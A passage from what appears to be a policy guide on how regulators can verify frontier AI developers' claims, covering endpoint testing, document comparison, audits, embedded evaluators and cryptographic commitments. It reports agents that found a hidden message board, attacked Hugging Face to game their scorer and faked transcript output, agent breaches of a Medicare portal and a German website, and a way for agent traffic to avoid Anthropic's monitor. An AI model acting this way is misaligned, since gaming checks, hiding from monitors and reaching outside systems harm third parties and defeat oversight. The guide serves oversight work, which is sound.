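Computer security offers a precedent. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, and CyberScoop reports that HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, is now urging companies to offer similar protection for AI research. A developer that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempts such research from conflicting terms "on a limited basis" and promises not to sue. But the statement covers only research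 that the tester reports to the developer, so someone who took a finding only to a regulator might have no protection. A developer can also withdraw a voluntary promise, and the recent American state laws on frontier models contain no equivalent. A legislature could fix both problems by protecting good-faith tests whether the tester reports to the developer or to a regulator.

### Checking which model is answering

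Tallow says that it deploys the model it tested. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check this kind of claim from answers alone. The tester sends the same prompts to a reference copy of the model and to the commercial service, collecting several answers to each prompt from both. The tester then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same character. The distance between the two sets is:

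distance = average agreement between reference answers + average agreement between service answers − 2 × average agreement between one of each

Suppose two reference answers agree in 60 positions on average, two service answers agree in 70, and a reference answer and a service answer agree in only 50. The distance is 60 + 70 − 2 × 50, or 30. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. To find out whether chance could explain a distance of 30, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random piles many times and count how often the piles are at least that far apart.

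In simulations with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that were watermarked or compressed to save money. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies they tested, and all of its endpoints passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

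A failed test doesn't prove fraud, because a provider may have compressed the model or set it up incorrectly. The test also requires a reference. Llama's published weights can serve as one, but Tallow doesn't publish its weights, so the official would have to save a set of Tallow's answers on the day of the filing and compare later answers with those. That could reveal a later change to the model, but not whether Tallow had tested the same model in the first place.

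A dishonest provider could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, examines this case and allows for differences in settings among honest providers. With that allowance, an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test had no power to detect a provider that used another model for 10% of 200 requests.

The newer method measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for anything that shifts all the answers together, and counts the answers that still stand out. It caught the same 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments, for under 16 cents in fees, and wrongly flagged endpoints that served only the claimed model at most 6.9% of the time. But it needs the claimed model's weights, and it never worked in one experiment, where the substitute was the previous release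 of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. That is close to the substitution a regulator would most want to catch.

For closed models, watching for changes is more practical. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first word or word fragment of each reply. They found 37 suspected changes, none of them among OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. The method would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. It gives ordinary customers a form of grey-box access, but only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on a large marketplace supplied the probabilities.

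The method of Chauvin and colleagues (2026) needs only the text of a model's replies. With randomness turned down to a minimum, a model usually begins its answer to a given prompt the same way every time. The researchers look for short prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely, so the model alternates between them. Even a slight change to the model tends to upset this balance, and one of the words stops appearing. They watched 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, which could be a serious limitation for frontier products.

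Very short answers can also help identify the family a model belongs to. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) does this using characteristic patterns in models' answers, such as the numbers they tend to give when asked for a random one. An official could use this method to check whose model Tallow Assist is built on.

A provider that recognises the monitoring prompts could answer them consistently while changing everything else, or it could block them. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on the marketplace, which ruled out one-token requests there, whatever OpenAI's reason was. A detected change might be anything from new chips to a retrained model, so the official mainly learns when it happened. If Tallow's answers changed on 3 March and Tallow filed nothing, the official can ask what happened that day.

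### Comparing what a company tells different audiences

Together AI's changelog was useful because the company wrote it for customers who needed to know which model they were getting. Documents written for investors, job applicants or other governments can be useful for similar reasons. The passages below are invented examples of what an official might find for Tallow.

| Document | What Tallow wrote | What to ask |
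|---|---|---|
| Securities filing | "Our assistant cut clients' refund costs by 12%" | Did training reward the model for this? |
| Job advertisement | An engineer will "reduce average conversation length" | Is conversation length part of the reward? |
| Training data summary filed in the EU | Sources include conversations with shoppers | Why does the filing here not mention them? |
| System card for the current version | Safety tests used version 2.1 | Why does the filing give results for version 2.0? |

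The securities filing and the job advertisement would support the official's suspicion that the model learned to end conversations quickly, but neither would prove it. Refund costs could have fallen because the model caught more fraud, and a job advertisement may describe a plan that the company later dropped. Filings in two countries can also differ because the laws define a term differently or cover different versions.

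Comparing what a developer tells different audiences takes a few days and needs no access to the model, so it makes sense to do it early. But the comparison will reveal few contradictions if the company's lawyers approve one text for every audience, and it won't reveal an honest mistake that appears in every document.

### Who can report a problem under SB 53

An employee may know that a filing omits something long before any document shows it. SB 53 protects a frontier developer's employees if their work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors, but lawmakers removed that protection, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. This could be a significant gap where a developer hires contractors to label data or attack its models, since they may be the first to see a problem. Outside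 evaluators who work on a developer's premises are presumably also unprotected unless another law covers them.

Employees are especially valuable for checking the summaries of internal risk that large developers send to the state, because those summaries are confidential and outside researchers cannot read them.

An official who receives a tip should try to confirm it without exposing the source. If a Tallow employee reports that the company rewards short conversations, the official can ask Tallow to list every reward it used, as though the question were routine. The regulator also needs a working channel for tips, unlike New York City's complaints hotline.

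### Compulsory demands

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no special law on frontier models, but it can investigate unfair or deceptive practices by businesses. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

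Such a demand can produce emails and test reports that staff wrote before they expected a regulator to read them. An agency concerned with deception would naturally compare these with the company's public claims. Requests without legal force tend to produce less. After the break-in at Hugging Face, members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records "to little avail", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

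The wording of a demand matters a great deal when the company has made an honest mistake. Before Anthropic noticed its faulty login tasks, a demand for all known cases of rewarded misconduct would have produced nothing about them, while a demand for the computer-use tasks and their scoring rules would have produced the evidence among many other tasks. The agency would then have needed engineers to review the tasks, or to run them and look for high scores that the model shouldn't have earned.

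### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI itself disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. None of these methods gave the public its first account of the incident. Customer testing could not have revealed the danger, because the main model involved was internal.

OpenAI was running tests in which agents had to break into target software. It meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They were looking for a way to trick the automatic scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were doing this, according to Fortune's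 *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that SB 53 usually gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured. The agents had behaved deceptively, but they did so during an evaluation, and the act counts dangerous deception only outside one. Before passing the bill, lawmakers had narrowed several categories of incident to those that cause actual harm.

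The exclusion for evaluations has a sensible purpose. Without it, developers would have to report bad behaviour that their tests were designed to provoke. But Hugging Face was a real company outside the test. A better rule would exclude behaviour that stays inside the test environment and require a report as soon as a model reaches someone else's system.

Hugging Face's chief executive called for compulsory disclosure on 3 August, 18 days before OpenAI asked California to extend the law, according to The Next Web. One objection to OpenAI's proposal is that smaller rivals could not easily afford to monitor models throughout development. That is no reason to delay a reporting duty, because telling the victim about a break-in costs very little.

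OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits. The terms of their work greatly affected what they could find out.

| Term | Effect |
|---|---|
| Six days at OpenAI's offices | AI agents had to read most of about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long |
| Seven agreed questions | The researchers did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or how training produced the behaviour |
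| Dates from 26 June to 13 July, which OpenAI set | They did not examine agents' use of secret message boards in May, or later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems |
| No queries to the main model | They could not repeat the situation with details changed |
| OpenAI could redact non-public information | Readers rely on METR's statement that it had flagged every redaction important to its conclusions |

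OpenAI was more helpful than these terms suggest. It had planned for two days but invited the researchers back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, but they later received a much broader set. To check its coverage, they picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity. Any official can use this technique when a company supplies two sets of records that should match.

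The records were not fully reliable, because agents had faked some of the output in at least 96 transcripts. These fakes looked like small trials, but the researchers couldn't rule out that they had missed more sophisticated tampering.

METR took no payment, although it accepted about $400,000 worth of computing credits for the analysis. It wrote that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this concern had influenced its judgement in drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. A public authority with its own right to the records would not have had this concern, because it would not have needed an invitation.

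A regulator mainly lacks evidence of what OpenAI knew and when. In a talk at a security conference in August, OpenAI described agents using unsanctioned message boards from May, weeks before the period the researchers examined. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the company seemed to have carried on as usual despite such warning signs. California's attorney general has announced an investigation, which could examine the question without OpenAI choosing the period covered.

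### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

During those months, an Australian official checking a claim that OpenAI's agents stayed within their permitted systems would have had no reason to doubt it. The portal's logs may have contained the evidence, but someone had to know to look for it. Mission Local mentions another case, in which agents took over a German website in May. The public learned of it only when Reuters reported it in September.

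Victims can be better witnesses than developers, because they keep their own records and have no reason to protect the model's reputation. Hugging Face, for example, published a timeline of the attack. An official can ask a developer to list every case in which a model accessed a system without permission, including during tests, and to state when each case happened, when the developer noticed it and when the developer told the victim. The list may be incomplete, but each victim can check its own entry, and a victim left off the list can prove the omission.

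## Choosing what access to ask for

Testing Tallow's product and comparing its documents will leave some claims unsettled. To check those, the official needs access that only Tallow can give. It makes sense to take these claims one at a time and ask for the least access that could show each one to be false. Asking for everything would probably be a mistake, because Tallow would resist and a small office couldn't examine it all.

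### Whether questions and answers are enough

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit, partly because testers can only sample a tiny share of the possible inputs. The rest of their argument is about what auditors could do with more access, which Charnock and colleagues also discuss in their January 2026 paper on external access.

An auditor with white-box access can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input or to the model's internal values would affect the output. The auditor can use them to search systematically for inputs that produce harmful behaviour instead of guessing. Changing the activations directly can reveal abilities that ordinary questioning misses. Fine-tuning the model on a dangerous task gives a more reliable estimate of the most it can do.

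White-box methods matter most for claims that something is absent, such as Tallow's claim that its model has no hidden objectives. But most of the evidence that these methods work comes from models whose weights are public, and in the *AuditBench* experiments they often made little difference. A clean white-box result may therefore be only somewhat stronger evidence than a clean black-box one.

### Why developers resist

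Developers worry first about theft. An attacker who steals a remote evaluator's login might be able to copy the model's weights or remove safety controls, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI.

The second worry is that access could expose developers' secrets. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and an evaluator who works for several developers may carry know-how from one to another. Access to training data and customers' conversations can also expose personal information.

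Goyal and colleagues point out that people have extracted training data and copied a model's abilities using only ordinary paid access. This weakens the case for refusing official black-box access, since any customer already poses the same risk. For deeper access, the risk is a better reason for careful safeguards than for refusal.

Developers also fear what an evaluator might find. A US federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, so a developer may expect an evaluator's notes to end up in a lawsuit. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance how to handle such orders, but they think developers will largely have to accept the risk, because an assessment that couldn't uncover anything embarrassing would be worthless.

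### Measuring how much access an auditor needs

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues tested how much access helps with three audit tasks. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied how far into the model the probe could reach, how many queries it had, and how large it was. The probe's size stood in for the auditor's computing power.

| Task | Models audited | Queries | What improved the audit most |
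|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect that the developer returned the response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Access to the model's internals |
| Detect a language model's lies | Four open-weight models | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | Access to one hidden layer |

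In the first task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If the averages are 0.6 and 0.5, the gap is 0.1. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for the larger probes, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Seeing the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, and the auditor mainly needs enough of them to estimate two averages.

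In the second task, a dishonest developer returned the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. To make the swap hard to notice, the researchers picked the most similar input that got the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. They measured detection with AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

With only the model's predictions, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no matter how many queries the probe had. Seeing the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average. The probe could then look at the hidden layers, the successive stages of calculation between input and output. The last layer added 0.06, the middle one almost nothing and the first one 0.05, which brought the average AUROC to about 0.69. The first layer plausibly keeps information about which question the model actually received, because it is closest to the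 input.

For the third task, the researchers used recorded conversations with four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters (a model's numerical weights). Each model was instructed either to answer true-or-false questions honestly or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

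| What the probe had | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Each further layer added at most 0.01, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The benefit of access also varied between models. The probe reached 0.91 on Google's Gemma from the text of the reply alone, but only 0.78 on Mistral's model, where more transcripts could make up for the missing layers. A rule based on tests of one model could therefore set the wrong level of access for another.

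The probes did much worse on three kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. In the first, a model claimed not to know the answer when a user stated a harmful purpose. In the second, it chose a different answer than usual under that kind of pressure, and in the third, it misdescribed itself. With full access and all the transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on these. On the second kind, the probes were close to guessing for two models. Training on more transcripts usually made the probes slightly worse on new kinds of lies, probably because they had learned features specific to the old kind.

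The fairness result should apply widely, because it follows from how averages work. The swap result is harder to extend to chatbots. The small classifiers took five numbers and gave a yes-or-no prediction, while a chatbot's reply usually shows which question it answers. But a developer could instead send the official's questions to a safer model, whose replies would look just as natural.

The lie result gives Tallow's regulator little reassurance. Nobody instructed Tallow's model to discourage refunds, and a probe trained on lies that a model was told to tell may partly have learned to recognise the instruction. If a developer cites a lie detector in a filing, the official should ask which kinds of lies it has caught beyond those it was trained on. The researchers also knew which replies were lies, which an official would have to find out some other way.

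Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and developers can sometimes trade one resource for another, for example by agreeing on more queries instead of deeper access. Charnock and colleagues are more sceptical in their January paper. They treat the types of access as mostly not interchangeable, since a backdoor can be very hard to find from outside even for someone who has the whole training dataset. Both views seem right, but for different claims. More queries can replace deeper access when the outputs contain the answer, as they do for a fairness gap, but not when the model or the developer is hiding it.

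For Tallow, the requests might look like this.

| Claim | Least access likely to refute it | Why less may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely gives harmful answers | Several thousand queries, with filters on and off | A customer account can't switch the filters off |
| Training rewarded following the shop's policy | The scoring rules and a random sample of training tasks | Good answers don't reveal what earned them |
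| Tallow deploys the model it tested | Digital fingerprints, with the official choosing which live server to check | Tallow could take both fingerprints from a stored copy |
| The model has no hidden objectives | Training data, fine-tuning and activations | A model that hides an objective may pass every ordinary test |

### Deeper access without a copy of the model

Structured access can address some of the developers' objections, because the weights never leave the developer. In the simplest version, the official receives only agreed values from each test, such as word probabilities or activations.

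A secure enclave goes further. It is a protected part of a computer that runs a program while hiding its contents, even from the computer's owner. The developer puts in the model, the official puts in the test, and only the agreed result comes out. This would also stop Tallow from learning the official's questions and training on them. But everyone involved still has to be online at the same time, and Charnock and colleagues expect privacy-preserving tools will have to become more efficient before anyone can use them reliably on a large scale.

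An official using an ordinary interface also has to trust the developer to run the right model, which is the problem in the swapped-answer experiment. Cryptographic methods might eventually make that trust unnecessary.

Charnock and colleagues classify access by how much of the model an evaluator can reach, how much information the evaluator gets, and how long the work can take. They combine these into three access levels and match each to a phrase in the EU's Code of Practice.

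| Level | Model | Information | Time | Phrase in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training, visible reasoning, and filters the evaluator can switch off | Standing instructions, subjects covered in training, list of safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, word probabilities and the filters' responses | AL1 plus detailed testing methods | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
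| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients and full access to the filters | AL2 plus a breakdown of the datasets and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 when a decision to release a model depends on the results. They think developers could already offer AL2 safely. In practice, evaluators have often had less than AL1. For example, Apollo Research and Britain's AISI had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues matched these levels to the code using their own interpretation, which a developer could dispute.

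The three columns can vary independently. A developer could offer fine-tuning but allow only a week to use it, so an official should ask for each element separately instead of accepting "AL2" as a description.

### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes another scale, easy to confuse with the first. Its AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

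- At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues considered this the best of current practice in January 2026 and recommend it for frontier AI generally.
- At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
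- At AAL-3, auditors take still less for granted and examine the company's systems, processes and risks more fully. The methods and organisations for this don't exist yet.
- At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect their conclusions. This isn't feasible yet either.

The scale is useful because it makes the possibility of deception explicit. At the levels now achievable, a developer that tried to mislead its auditor might succeed. A regulator that expects honest mistakes could reasonably accept an AAL-1 or AAL-2 audit for many claims. If it suspects fraud, it should seek evidence that doesn't depend on Tallow, such as records from Tallow's customers.

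Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Findings from an audit of Tallow Assist might lapse once Tallow retrains the model or gives it a new tool, such as one that lets it issue refunds itself.

Brundage formerly led policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. Its funders include Fathom, which campaigns for licensed AI verifiers, and the AI Underwriting Company, according to Fortune (2026). AVERI has also taken donations from non-executive employees of AI developers. Several of the funders may benefit if audits become common, though none of this makes the scale wrong.

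### Evaluators inside the company

In the first trial of embedded assessment, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The monitoring covered only traffic labeled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Changing a single setting could remove that label from an agent's traffic, which would then avoid the monitor. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

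The trial was very small, and outsiders had to wait for the details. METR's 26-page report went to Anthropic, and only some METR staff received a redacted version, according to METR (2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, gave more findings and also covered Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose a much more extensive arrangement. Evaluators would work continuously, examining how the developer monitors its agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models behave as intended. They would have the same access as the developer's own risk assessors, and the developer would have to give reasons for refusing any request for more access. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter and take serious unresolved concerns to the board, or eventually to a government body.

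Continuous access would be particularly useful for finding out what a model has learned. Bad behaviour can increase during training and then become hidden because the model stops writing about it, so the finished version may show no sign of it. For example, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% at the start of one stage of training to over 20% later. An evaluator with saved copies from different points in training could follow such changes.

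Evaluators could also test a random sample of the training tasks for unintended rewards. Around half of Anthropic's computer-use tasks had flaws, so a random sample of ten would have had only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing no flawed tasks. The reviewer would still have had to recognise the flaw.

By October, six METR staff were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require narrow redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Both get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

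OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Arrangement | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial at Anthropic, March 2026 | One evaluator, three weeks, part of the monitoring system | Full report to Anthropic; more details public in May |
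| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six evaluators with employee-like access | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors, from November 2026 | Agreed separately with each | Independent; OpenAI can redact and request delays |
| GovAI proposal | Monitoring, permissions and alignment, continuously | Detailed report every quarter; narrow redactions |

How much the public learns depends heavily on how developers use these rights. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older, weaker terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, though it removed nothing.

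METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed two weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had far more access this time, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

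METR describes Anthropic's right in that assessment as covering any non-public information, which sounds much broader than "narrow". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting companies redact only security, legally privileged, commercially sensitive and third-party confidential material, and barring them from removing a finding just because it was unfavourable. But "commercially sensitive" could cover nearly everything about how fast a company's research is moving. A regulator negotiating such terms should ask who decides when the two sides disagree.

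Access to the private version of Anthropic's August report still let METR reach a conclusion that no outsider could have worked out. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

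*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was also less certain than the public one. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just under two, and it added that an overall speed-up of more than two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's public statement may have been accurate, but it gave readers little idea how close its estimate was to two.

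### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled way to fund such work and no standard for what evaluators should see or report. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a finding that discouraged adoption could hurt that business.

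Refusing payment doesn't remove the pressure entirely, as METR acknowledged after its Hugging Face investigation. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that evaluators have full editorial control and no significant commercial ties to the developer, and that they disclose other conflicts. They also suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can take a job with a developer they assessed. Senior American bank examiners must wait a year after leaving their agency before they can accept paid work from a bank they supervised.

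A more ambitious idea is for the government to license private verifiers, usually called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promotes a version in which the government sets safety outcomes, licensed organisations compete to check whether AI systems meet them, and developers volunteer for checks in return for a mark of trust and more legal certainty. Supporters argue that specialists can update their methods more easily than a legislature can.

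The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require such audits of the largest developers. The verifiers would report to federal overseers. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers. Their certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

The main objection to these plans is that, under most of them, developers would choose and pay their verifier. A strict verifier could then lose customers to a lenient one, so the competition that supporters value might lower standards. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published by AI Frontiers and also by the Institute for Law and AI, raises this objection and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimates the danger loses its own money.

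An opinion article in Fortune (2026) defends the FRONTIER Act by pointing out that public companies don't decide whether their own accounts pass an audit. But they do pay their auditors, and after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s Congress created a board to inspect auditing firms. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw a firm's accreditation. They also want standard contracts that would stop developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, recommends public registers of assessors, peer review and publication of disciplinary decisions. These measures would make it riskier for a verifier to be lenient, but the developer would still be its customer.

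Insurance also has problems. Insurers have been retreating from AI and lack data on the frequency and size of the losses it causes, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. CSIS also believes that private insurers couldn't absorb a catastrophe that hit many customers at once, and that Congress should prepare government support for such losses. That support would weaken the incentive the essay relies on, because insurers would no longer bear the full cost of their worst mistakes. An insurer would also need someone to examine the model, and CSIS recommends licensing verifiers. The main advantage of insurance may be that the insurer, not the developer, would choose the examiner.

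A regulator could get the same advantage more directly by assigning an assessor from a public register and paying for the work with a levy on all developers. The developer would still pay part of the cost but couldn't reward a favourable result. The regulator should probably control publication too, because some employers covered by New York City's hiring law paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

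### Relying on someone else's access

METR's staff at Anthropic don't work for the government, unlike the permanent inspectors at American nuclear plants and the largest banks, with whom people often compare embedded evaluators. A regulator that reads METR's report has only the published version unless it can demand more.

The full version often exists, because developers usually see it before publication. An official with the power to request documents should therefore ask for the unredacted report and any appendices. Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors would sometimes share these with regulators. A regulator without that legal power could accept an outside assessment as evidence only if the full report is shared.

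The official also needs to separate what the assessor observed from what the developer said. Suppose an assessor writes this about Tallow:

> We spent three weeks at Tallow's offices in October. We chose 50 of its 4,000 training tasks at random and found none that rewarded ending a conversation early. Tallow told us that it used no other tasks for version 2.1. It removed two paragraphs from this report, neither of which affects our conclusions.

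The second sentence is good evidence, but by the calculation used earlier for Tallow's safety tests, finding no faults in 50 tasks is compatible with a fault rate of almost 6%, so around 230 of the 4,000 tasks could still reward short conversations. The third sentence is only Tallow's own claim, which the official could check against the training logs. The fourth depends on the assessor's judgement, which the official could test by asking to read the two paragraphs. If Tallow released version 2.2 in November, the official would also need to know which training tasks had changed.

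## Proofs that keep the model and data secret

Tallow could prove some statements about its model and training data without letting anyone outside the company see them. The table lists the main methods, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Method | What it proves | What the official must trust | Largest model so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A model that Tallow produces later is the one it had on the filing date | The fingerprinting method, and whoever compares the fingerprints | Any size |
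| Trusted hardware | A particular model got a particular result on a particular test | The maker of the chip | 8 billion parameters, compressed |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | A committed model produced the answer | The mathematics and the checking software | 400.7 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Stated training steps on committed data produced the weights | The same, and that the data is genuine | 13 billion parameters, for fine-tuning |
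| Proof of training data | A training record is probably accurate, apart from small omissions | Statistical tests that a clever developer might beat | 1 billion parameters |

### Fingerprints of the weights

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one number in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string. A developer can publish the hash of its weights to commit itself to those weights without showing them.

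*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) says a commitment must be binding, so that the developer can't later produce a different model that matches it, and hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the model. A plain hash isn't fully hiding, because if Tallow Assist were an exact copy of a public model, anyone could hash that model and notice the match. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by adding a secret random number before hashing.

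For Tallow, the procedure might go like this:

1. On the day of the filing, Tallow hashes its weights together with a secret random number and files the hash.
2. The official then chooses test questions that Tallow hasn't seen.
3. Before the test, someone whom both sides trust hashes the copy that Tallow has loaded, using the same random number, and compares the result with the filed hash.
4. The official records the test result under that hash.

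Tallow has to commit before the official chooses the questions. Luck and colleagues found that a developer who knows the test data in advance can produce a valid proof of over 99% accuracy for a model that scores under 30% on fresh data. They reviewed nine published certification schemes and judged six at least partly vulnerable to this.

They also calculated how many fresh questions an auditor needs. Suppose the auditor draws 10,000 and allows a measured error rate up to 2 percentage points above the limit. A model whose true error rate is more than 4 points above the limit would then pass less than once in 1,000 audits. That margin is too wide for rare harmful answers, for which the earlier 3/n bound is more useful.

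Every update to the weights, however small, changes the hash. Tallow would have to file the new hash with a date and a note of what changed, and the old test results would remain attached to the old version. Tallow could easily file a hash every week but might struggle to repeat all the tests that often. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so the official and Tallow should agree in advance which changes require which tests.

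Tallow should also commit to its standing instructions and filters, since it could change them without changing the weights. Compressing the weights to save money changes the hash even if Tallow hasn't retrained the model.

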